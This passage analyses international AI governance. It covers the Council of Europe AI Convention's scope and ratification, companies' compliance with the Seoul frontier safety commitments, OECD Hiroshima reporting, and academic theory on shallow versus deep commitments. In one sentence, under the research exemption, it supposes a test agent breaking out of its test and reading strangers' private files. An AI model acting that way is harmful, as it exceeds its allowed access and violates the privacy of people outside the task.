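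Each party must make sure that AI activities are consistent with its human rights obligations, and must try to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions. It must have measures on transparency, accountability, discrimination and privacy, and a way for people to complain if an AI system violates their rights. People affected should get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or substantially influenced. Each party must also have measures for managing risk, including tests before first use "where appropriate", and must assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

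Each party to the Convention must assign one or more independent bodies to oversee compliance. It must also report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so one party can't take another to court under the Convention unless the other agrees. Any party can withdraw with a little over three months' notice.

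Many of the duties leave governments a good deal of freedom. Parties must "adopt or maintain" measures, and the explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024) says that existing laws may therefore be enough, and that administrative measures, guidance and other steps that are not legally binding may be too. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but governments are likely to cite it.

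A binding treaty can commit a government or company to less than a firmly worded political text does. For instance, the developers who signed the Paris Call promised to have ways of shutting down their models, but the Convention does not require this.

### Companies, national security and research

The Convention's most important clause for frontier AI concerns companies. Parties must apply the Convention to public authorities and to private organisations acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, they must "address risks and impacts". Each government declares whether it will do this by applying the Convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary.

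Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations, which take different approaches to companies. Norway will apply the Convention's obligations to them, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act, as the European Commission (2025) had proposed. A developer could therefore face legal duties under the Convention in Norway and much looser arrangements in Ukraine.

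The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that the lack of clarity about scope harms legal certainty, especially since companies do so much of the development of AI. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the scope to the setting in which governments negotiated the treaty. Human rights treaties usually bind states, which then regulate companies, so this treaty could be expected to reach companies somewhat indirectly. The negotiators could still have required every party to apply the same obligations to companies, but they did not. They expected governments' approaches to develop over time.

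Parties need not apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. Opinio Juris also objects to this as a "blanket exemption", which slightly overstates it. The Convention still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses, and it covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. Outsiders will rarely be able to check whether a government is invoking national security honestly. National defence falls outside the Convention altogether.

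The research exemption may matter more for frontier models. The Convention does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This excludes much of what a developer does with a model in its own laboratory. The Convention might cover a test if an agent broke out of it and read strangers' private files, but the parties have yet to interpret the clause. Frontier models, capability thresholds and loss of control do not appear in the text.

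### Signed by 21, ratified by one

Signing the Convention does not bind a country to its rules. Until it decides whether to ratify, a signatory need only avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. On 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the EU had ratified, at a meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

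The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The Convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the fifth ratification. Even if four more governments had ratified the day after the October listing, the Convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

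None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, because the EU acts for them, and under EU law its ratification will bind them too. The three required Council of Europe member states will therefore probably be countries outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the UK. American ratification looks unlikely for now. The United States signed in September 2024, before the change of administration, and Vice President Vance used his speech in Paris five months later largely to warn against regulation. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only after the Convention is in force, with the unanimous consent of the parties.

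The table sets the texts beside the Qatar–Bahrain Minutes.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Typical wording | Ratification clause | Treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar–Bahrain Minutes, 1990 | Foreign ministers | "The following was agreed" | No | Yes, as the Court held |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Resolve"; "as appropriate" | No | No |
| GPAI declaration, July 2024 | Ministers, by consensus | Beliefs, aims and decisions about GPAI | No | Almost certainly not |
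| Paris Call, 2026 | Leaders and companies | "Commit" | No | Probably not |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States and the EU | "Shall" | Yes | Yes, but not in force |

### How voluntary texts gain legal force

A non-binding text can gain legal force when lawmakers or treaty negotiators adopt part of it. For example, the Convention's negotiators took their definition of an AI system from the OECD's voluntary Recommendation, using the version adopted in November 2023. That definition will determine which systems the binding treaty covers. According to the explanatory report, the negotiators chose it partly because of the quality of the OECD's work and partly to help countries use the same terms.

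A law can also give a voluntary standard legal effect without copying it. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reports that in October 2026 the European Commission published a reference to EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. The standard explains how providers of high-risk AI systems can set up a quality management system. Using it is voluntary, but the authorities presume that a provider who does so meets the Act's requirements on quality management. Other providers have to show compliance in another way. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar but weaker effect. Signing it is also voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to help show that they are meeting their duties under the Act.

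### Influence or resemblance?

California's SB 53 appears to be the clearest case of a summit promise leading to a legal duty for frontier developers. At Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, but a company that broke this promise would have damaged only its reputation. SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow such a framework. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that violate the law.

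In the findings at the start of the law, California's legislators noted that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. This is good evidence that companies' practice influenced the law, but weaker evidence that the Seoul summit did, because the findings refer to industry practice in general, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks in 2023, before the summit. The summit probably spread the practice to more companies and so made it easier to turn into law, but that is an inference.

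The link between the Seoul commitments and the EU's rules is weaker still. Experts drafted the EU's code of practice after the summit, and developers who sign it agree to prepare a safety framework similar to the one companies promised in Seoul. But the underlying duties come from the AI Act, which the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, two months before the companies made their promises. The Seoul commitments therefore cannot be the source of those duties, though they may have affected how developers carry them out.

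Bletchley's influence on the Council of Europe's treaty is better documented. According to the treaty's explanatory report, the negotiators took into account the OECD AI Principles, UNESCO's Recommendation, the Hiroshima Process code and the AI Act, among other instruments, and "elements" of three political declarations, including Bletchley's, also inspired the negotiations. The report does not identify these elements, and the treaty does not deal with Bletchley's main concern, catastrophic harm from the most capable models.

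GPAI is not mentioned among the instruments or the declarations, although its ministers adopted their December 2023 declaration before the Convention was complete. Where GPAI's declarations resemble the Convention, the most likely explanation is that both draw on the OECD AI Principles.

Bletchley had a documented influence on the Convention, but this has not yet created a new legal duty for any company. The EU, the only party to have ratified so far, plans to meet its obligations concerning the private sector mainly through the AI Act, which was already law. Companies selling AI systems in the EU must comply with that Act whether or not the Convention takes effect.

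## Whether the commitments can be measured, and what measurement shows

Whether a commitment is legally binding is separate from whether it can be measured, and international AI texts contain all four combinations. If a company makes an unenforceable promise to publish a document by a certain date, anyone can check whether it did. A binding commitment can be almost impossible to check if its wording is loose enough.

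| | Measurable | Hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention must report to the other parties within two years of joining | The same parties must try to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions |
| Not binding | Companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit | Participants at the New Delhi summit "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations" |

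The convention is not in force, so its two duties do not apply to anyone yet. Once it takes effect, the duty to report will be simple to check, because the other parties would notice a missing report. The second duty will be harder to check, because the parties could disagree for years about whether a government had tried hard enough to protect its parliament from AI.

### Six questions

A commitment is measurable if an outsider can tell whether a named actor has done a specified thing by a given time. Six questions help to establish this:

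1. Who acts? A named company or ministry is a better answer than "we".
2. What act? "Publish" describes an act, while "cooperate" could describe almost anything.
3. By when? Without a date, a promise can be late but never broken.
4. What can an outsider observe? A secret meeting may fulfil a promise without leaving any public trace.
5. Who reports? Someone has to say what happened, and this can be the actor itself.
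6. Who checks? Someone other than the actor needs the job of comparing the report with the facts.

The first four questions mostly concern wording, which negotiators can fix in an afternoon. The last two concern institutions, which need staff and money.

The table applies the questions to six promises. A clear answer scores 1, a partial answer ½ and a missing answer 0.

| Promise | Who acts? | What act? | By when? | What can be observed? | Who reports? | Who checks? | Total |
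|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley governments "resolve" to intensify and sustain cooperation on frontier risks | All of them jointly: ½ | Unspecified: 0 | No date: 0 | No starting level to compare with: 0 | Nobody: 0 | Nobody: 0 | ½ |
| Seoul ministers intend to develop proposals for risk thresholds | All of them, with companies and others: ½ | Develop proposals: 1 | Before the French summit: 1 | Proposals, if anyone publishes them: ½ | Nobody: 0 | Nobody: 0 | 3 |
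| Companies at Seoul pledge to publish safety frameworks | Each named company: 1 | Publish a framework on severe risks: 1 | By the French summit: 1 | A public document: 1 | The company: 1 | Nobody: 0 | 5 |
| GPAI's 2026 project to develop an AI Policy Toolkit | OECD secretariat: 1 | Develop the toolkit: 1 | No date: 0 | A public website: 1 | The secretariat: 1 | GPAI's Plenary: 1 | 5 |
| Organisations report under the Hiroshima framework | Whoever volunteers: ½ | Answer a questionnaire: 1 | Yearly, but only encouraged: ½ | Published answers: 1 | The organisation: 1 | Nobody: 0 | 4 |
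| Signatories of the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security (the Paris Call of November 2026) create a shared public repository | All of them jointly: ½ | Create it, with contents left open: ½ | No date: 0 | A public repository: 1 | Nobody: 0 | Nobody: 0 | 2 |

The scores are rough. They give each question equal weight, and another reader might change some of them by half a point or a point. Those changes would probably not affect the order at the top and bottom.

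The second and third rows come from the same summit and have the same deadline, but the companies made their promises individually, while the ministers made theirs jointly. When the deadline passed, outsiders could therefore list the companies that had not published anything, but no particular minister had broken a promise when no proposals for thresholds appeared in public.

The repository has a different weakness. According to the text on the Government of the Netherlands website, it "could" hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. Nobody is assigned to run it. If it does not exist in 2030, the signatories can still say they are working on it.

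A promise can score high without being important. The AI Policy Toolkit scores 5 because it is routine office work with staff responsible for it, and the OECD released it within months, but it has little to do with frontier risk.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

The company pledge is part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and names the 16 original signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. This group was much broader than the ten mostly American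 companies at Bletchley Park.

The eight numbered commitments fall under three outcomes. The first is that companies manage risk. They commit to assess their models across the whole life cycle, including before release, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They also commit to explain how they will keep risk below the thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one. If they can't keep the risk below the thresholds, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all. They also commit to keep investing in their ability to do these things.

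The second outcome is accountability inside the company, with assigned roles and enough resources. The third is transparency. Companies report publicly on how they carry out the commitments and explain whether outsiders help assess their models, frameworks or compliance. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

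The commitments state that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and they ask for specific examples of intolerable situations. But each company sets the level of its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". A company could therefore meet the requirement with a threshold that its models are unlikely ever to reach.

To show how they had met the commitments, companies were to publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives the deadline as the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. It also describes a similar initiative by 17 Chinese developers, who committed to manage risk throughout development and deployment and to define "realistic" baselines for safety risks.

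01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined the Seoul commitments later. Officials last added names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, according to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

### Who met the deadline

Nobody was officially responsible for checking, so outside groups did it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a public list of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The version from soon after the Paris summit lists ten finished frameworks and a draft from xAI. Nine of the ten came from original signatories, so a little over half of the 16 probably met the deadline. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives a total of 12 by May 2025, after the addition of Nvidia.

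The table shows all 20 signatories, using METR's early list and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as it stood in December 2025.

| Record | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework published by the summit or soon after | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Only a draft at first, replaced later in 2025 | xAI |
| Published late | Nvidia |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
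| Nothing published by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

IBM summarised how it already governs AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document is about severe risks from frontier models, which is why counts of the companies that have not complied differ. METR lists six companies with no framework, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories as having failed to honour the commitment. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, as well as companies from France, the United States, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

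The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard than METR and found worse results. A week after the summit, it graded the 16 original signatories and judged that ten had failed to fulfil every component of the pledge in public. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Meta counted as a failure even though it had published a framework. METR records whether a suitable document exists. The Midas Project also judged whether the document was good enough, and considered the risk thresholds vague even at OpenAI and Microsoft. Both approaches are reasonable, but only METR's is close to a pure measurement, because two people can easily agree on whether a suitable document exists.

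The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, records no published framework for Mistral or Zhipu (now called Z.ai). These were the two most closely watched companies that missed the deadline, and they were almost 16 months late. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it may have a framework that it has not made public. An unpublished framework would help European regulators but would not fulfil the promise made in Seoul.

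Missing the deadline does not seem to have done Mistral much political harm. In November 2026 it signed the Paris Declaration, whose signatories cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork for their own.

At Bletchley, four large developers agreed to give the UK's testing institute access to models before release. This earlier promise was much harder to track because such access leaves no public document, so outsiders depended on what journalists could find out. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relays a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given access.

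### How the frameworks have changed

Companies have revised their frameworks since the deadline, and some revisions made them more thorough. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's framework now also covers manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. Anthropic has committed to third-party audits. In the second version of its framework, Meta promises to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave, including whether it accepts being shut down, and to report how test results compare with that description.

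But the frameworks have become weaker on their most demanding point, the pledge to pause alone if a model approaches a red line. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided this pledge. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Institute's reviewers wrote that a "moving goalpost" had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

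The companies presumably reason that if one careful developer stops and the others continue, one of the others will build the dangerous capability anyway, perhaps with less care. This may be right as an argument about risk, but it is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text. In that text, companies committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their threshold, and they made no exception for cases where a competitor goes ahead.

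Whether they have broken the Seoul promise is less clear, because the text allows companies to change their approaches. The signatories wrote that these approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", might evolve as the science did, and the promise not to deploy is in paragraph IV. A company that changes its approach must announce this publicly and give its reasons. Read literally, these terms let a developer drop its pause pledge and still comply. That seems to defeat the purpose of the pledge, and the mention of evolving science suggests that the drafters had new evidence in mind more than commercial pressure. Still, outsiders can check only whether a company published its reasons, and cannot show that the reasons were inadequate.

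METR lists a company as having a framework whether the current version is stronger or weaker than the one that met the deadline. Anyone measuring the promise over time therefore has to keep the old versions and compare them.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The Hiroshima Process began in 2023 under Japan's G7 presidency. That October, G7 leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The code lists 11 actions, including identifying and reducing risks before and after release, reporting publicly on what systems can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting models against theft, and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

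The code had no procedure for checking whether anyone followed it. The G7's ministers took up the problem in their Trento Declaration in March 2024, and the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor voluntary use of the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, and launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

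Organisations fill in the questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. The questions cover seven areas, including risk assessment, security, transparency and incident handling. In the first version, organisations described their practices largely in their own words. This suited a varied group of companies, but UDLAP, a Mexican university, notes that it also made the answers harder to use.

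The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026. It has different questions for organisations that build models, build applications or only use AI, and it covers newer technology such as agents. Organisations can refer to tools in the OECD's catalogue instead of describing them from scratch. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* adds that the new version has more closed questions, which should make answers easier to compare. Closed questions also give companies less room to avoid a subject or to describe an unusual safeguard.

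### What the reports cover

The first reporting deadline was 15 April 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced reports from 19 organisations, and 25 had reported by the end of the year. Amazon had pledged to take part in the first round but filed on 31 October, six months late.

By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published 35 reports in the second cycle, up from 25 in the first, but the increase is a poor measure of participation by frontier AI developers. Only 16 of the first 25 organisations had reported again, and the 19 newcomers include the Paris transport operator RATP, the advertising company Criteo and several small French firms. A preparatory school in South Korea reported in both cycles. The only large frontier developers with second-cycle reports are Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and probably Google. Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, reported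 for the first time.

The OECD partly wanted this, since it had designed the second version to attract small and medium-sized businesses. GPAI's ministers had also supported wider participation in February. But a framework that started with developers of advanced systems could gain participants every year while covering less of frontier AI development.

Meta and xAI have not reported in either cycle, and neither has any Chinese developer. By the end of November, Amazon had not filed a second report and Mistral had never filed any. Both were among the 55 organisations that the OECD named in May as having pledged to use the new version. About 20 of the 55 had a published report six months later. That is a low rate for such an undemanding pledge, but the others have not strictly broken it, because the OECD accepts reports at any time and 1 September was only the cut-off for inclusion in its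 next analysis.

### No verification

The OECD states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports before publishing them. Participating organisations can appear under the Hiroshima Process brand, but the OECD says this does not certify that they comply with the code. An organisation could therefore describe a testing programme that barely exists without the procedure detecting it.

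Publication puts some pressure on companies to answer honestly, because employees, customers and competitors can read the answers and a false statement might lead to a lawsuit. The pressure is strongest for claims that outsiders can check, such as whether a company has published test results for a model. It is weak for claims about internal security, because the employees who know the truth may have signed confidentiality agreements.

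For full verification, the OECD would need technical staff and access to companies' systems, and the companies that now take part voluntarily might withdraw. As a compromise, it could check a few claims from each report or ask companies for evidence that would not reveal secrets.

The OECD analyses the reports as a group. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* mentions a study of the first 25, and in late 2026 it began a series of articles on the second cycle, starting with *Inside AI risk management*. The second article, *Governing agentic AI*, is about how organisations govern AI agents. Such analyses can show which practices organisations claim to have, but not whether they actually have them or whether the companies that chose to report resemble those that did not.

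### Studies that score companies

Several groups have gone beyond counting documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the French organisation SaferAI, assesses the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

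All 12 frameworks scored low. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be natural in such a young field, whereas aviation has had decades to develop its methods. Their more worrying finding is that the commitments are often so vague that outsiders cannot predict what a company would do, judge whether its planned response would be adequate, or determine afterwards whether it complied.

The study's main limitation is that it scores only the companies' written frameworks. A company may test its models more carefully than its framework describes, or it may ignore the framework. The scoring weights also reflect the researchers' opinion of what matters. Someone who cared most about theft of model weights could reasonably rank the companies differently.

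The *AI Safety Index* assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six fields, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. They used public evidence and the companies' survey answers. The Institute averaged their grades on the American four-point scale, where a C is 2.0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Signed at Seoul? | Framework published? | Hiroshima report, by June 2026? |
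|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Yes | No | No |

The four companies with the best grades all signed at Seoul and published a framework, and the top three also filed Hiroshima reports. Part of this link between keeping commitments and scoring well is automatic, because the index counts the same commitments among its indicators. There are also exceptions, as xAI signed and published a framework but scored below Alibaba, which did neither, and Mistral signed but had the lowest score.

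The index has other weaknesses. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the Institute does not publish individual grades. One indicator is whether a company answered the Institute's survey, and the four companies that did not answer have the four lowest scores. They may be less safe, or they may have given reviewers less information. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Endorsement is a political position and is weak evidence of how carefully a company tests its models.

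The index describes Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but based on Anthropic's own answer to the survey rather than an independent check.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on commitments they made outside the summits, to the US government in 2023. It relies heavily on what companies have published about themselves, as external studies usually must, so a company that keeps a promise without publishing evidence of it can look the same as one that breaks it.

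One remedy is a compliance review, in which a third party gets access to the company and examines whether it follows its own framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* argues for such reviews because outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their frameworks. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning them. The reviews would fill the gap in the sixth column of the scoring table, though the company would choose and pay the reviewer. They also take the framework as given, so a company with very lax rules could pass easily.

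### Scoring governments

Governments' compliance receives much less scrutiny than companies'. The best-known scheme for scoring summit promises comes from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. Its analysts select commitments from each G7 summit and score every member on each one, giving +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none.

This scale works well for AI commitments when leaders promised to do something specific, but if they promised to "promote" or "advance" something, almost any activity counts. For example, a government that had undertaken to promote the Hiroshima code might get the top score for holding a conference and issuing a press release. The scale also can't easily show that a government acted because of the summit, since it may have already planned the same policy.

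The OECD has an index of countries' progress in carrying out its Recommendation on AI. The index gives GPAI's members a common measure, but a country could score well through research funding and training programmes without being able to test a frontier model.

No comparable score exists for the summit declarations. The New Delhi declaration would be hard to score because its participants mainly took note of things. The Seoul ministers' statement is a better candidate, and the public result for its most specific item is already known.

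Partnership on AI, which has more than 150 partner organisations, plans to fill part of this gap. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, it announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will document what they are doing to make AI trustworthy and what effect it has had. The hub is also meant to track actions resulting from international summits. An annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, will assess the material. The hub should open to the public in spring 2027, shortly before the Geneva summit.

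The organisation's head, Rebecca Finlay, said the field had enough principles and lacked proof. Her hub could help if it records every promise, kept or not, with its date and who made it. But organisations have been invited to describe their own actions, and those with nothing to show are unlikely to volunteer. The first contributors include a BBC production unit and a dialogue series on middle powers, but no frontier developers. The announcement calls the annual report independent but does not explain who will verify the entries.

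### Keeping a promise and reducing risk

Even a perfect record of compliance would not show that AI had become safer. A promise reduces risk only if the company or government does what it promised, behaves differently as a result, and makes serious harm less likely by doing so. Almost all of the evidence above is about whether promises were kept.

The second step is to compare the results with what would have happened anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul commitments. The summit can therefore account for at most seven of the nine frameworks that original signatories published around the deadline, and some of those seven companies may already have been planning one. The summit's effect on the frameworks' content is even harder to isolate, because companies copy one another and new laws have encouraged similar content.

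Companies' release decisions would be better evidence of whether their frameworks constrain them. A framework constrained a company if the company delayed a release because a model crossed one of the framework's thresholds, but not if it rewrote the framework and released the model on schedule. Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct such decisions from test reports and successive versions of a framework, but companies rarely publish the internal discussion.

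The third step cannot be measured directly, because nobody can count the catastrophes that did not occur. Incident counts are an unreliable substitute. They can rise because systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them, or because companies have started reporting honestly. A drop in reports after a new promise might mean that fewer incidents occurred or that staff had learned not to report them.

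A company may also reduce risk by breaking a commitment, for example if it abandons a threshold because new research shows it was testing for the wrong thing. DeepSeek made no commitments at Seoul, so it broke none, but that doesn't make its models safer. And if careful developers keep their commitments but lose customers to less careful ones, the total risk may hardly change.

In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, propose that developers release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds of capability. They want the UN to build a common baseline from existing texts, including the OECD AI Principles, the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. An outsider could then ask whether a given model had passed a given test before a given date. The answer would be better evidence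 of danger than whether the developer had published a policy. The test would still have to be a good one, and governments would first have to agree on the thresholds, a task the Seoul ministers set themselves for February 2025.

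## Arguments for and against forums that cannot bind

Nearly everything ministers have agreed on AI safety is voluntary. Sceptics think such agreements achieve little, while defenders think effective rules often begin as voluntary agreements. Scholars have debated the same question in other fields for decades. Three of those fields, nuclear security, money laundering and the ozone layer, have results for comparison.

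### The sceptical argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Governments promise only what they would do anyway.
2. Nothing happens to those that break their promises.
3. The governments and companies that matter most can stay out.
4. Meetings therefore take the place of action.

The first three all have examples in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety frameworks before Seoul, Mistral missed the Seoul deadline but still signed the Paris Call, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not join the Call.

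The fourth step does not follow from the others, which show only that meetings change little. Meetings replace action only if governments would do more without them. A minister might, for instance, use a summit declaration as an excuse not to legislate. This is hard to test, but the EU and California both passed laws covering frontier models after the summits began, so the meetings did not prevent legislation there.

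### Why a good record can mislead

In the early 1990s, several scholars argued that governments mostly keep their treaties even when nobody threatens to punish them. Among them were Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, whose article *On Compliance* appears in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007). They thought governments often broke treaties unintentionally, because the terms were ambiguous or they lacked the staff and money to carry them out. On this view, advice, funding and openness work better than sanctions.

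Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but doubted that it meant much. They imagined a school official who counts the mistakes that school orchestras make at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals. She finds no difference and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to make and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

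The official needs a measure of how difficult a commitment is. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose "depth", which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Governments can keep a shallow agreement without enforcement because they gain little by breaking it.

They illustrate this with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. Both benefit if they cut tariffs together, but each would do better still, for a while, by raising its own tariff again while the other's stayed low. The treaty holds only if the other country's response would cost the cheat at least as much as it gained. In standard notation, the condition is:

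D − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) × (C − N)

A country gets C in each period when both keep the treaty, D in the period when it cheats, and N in each of the k periods of punishment that follow. The discount factor δ, which is 0.95 in the example, reflects the lower value of later periods. Deeper cuts raise the temptation to cheat faster than they raise the benefits of the treaty. Sustaining a 5% cut takes a threat of two periods of punishment, while even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

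The history they cite mostly fits. In the SALT II arms treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union left themselves room to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. Countries seriously violated the much more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. The United States built two aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons over the limit, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for a country that broke the rules to block retaliation.

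Exceptions include the deep cuts in nuclear missiles at the end of the Cold War, which Downs and colleagues discount because the Soviet system was collapsing. They may be right, but their argument depends heavily on guessing what governments would have done without an agreement.

The companies' promises at Seoul fit the theory well. Publishing a framework requires little of a company. A promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too risky is much deeper, because a company that keeps it could lose customers to competitors. Four leading developers have since weakened or voided the deeper promise.

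But the theory does not favour treaties over voluntary texts. The agreements that Downs and colleagues found shallow were mostly treaties, and the Council of Europe's AI convention, with its loose duties and no compulsory court, could prove shallow too. Deep commitments need enforcement, which legal form alone does not provide. Guzman (2003) lists the treaty form as only one of several ways to increase what a state loses by breaking an agreement, along with mandatory dispute settlement and monitoring. Governments could agree to monitoring without a treaty.

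### What governments gain from softer texts

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) defines hard law as obligations that are legally binding, precise, and subject to the authority of a third party such as a court. Soft law is weaker in one or more of these respects. The Council of Europe's convention is legally binding but soft in the other two respects, while the company pledges at Seoul were fairly precise but neither binding nor subject to any third party. Abbott and Snidal find that governments, companies and activists often prefer softer forms, which have their own advantages.

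One argument for forums that cannot bind is speed. The Paris statement of 2025 took months, while the Council of Europe's convention is still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature. Non-binding texts are also easier to revise. The OECD replaced its questionnaire for AI developers after less than 16 months, which would be very fast for a treaty amendment. AI changes so quickly that a precise treaty rule could be out of date before enough parliaments had approved it.

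Another advantage is that reluctant governments will sign non-binding texts. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and the US government can join a political text without the Senate's consent. Non-binding texts have also led to institutions and shared terms, such as the Network and the OECD's definition of an AI system.

Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, give two further reasons to choose soft law. First, when governments face a coordination problem, in which everyone gains from using the same standard, nobody has a reason to cheat, so agreeing on a standard is enough. A common format for reporting test results is probably like this, but a promise to delay a profitable model is not. Second, punishment often hurts both sides. A government that blocks trade with an offender loses that trade too, so governments may prefer a weaker promise that does them less harm to enforce.

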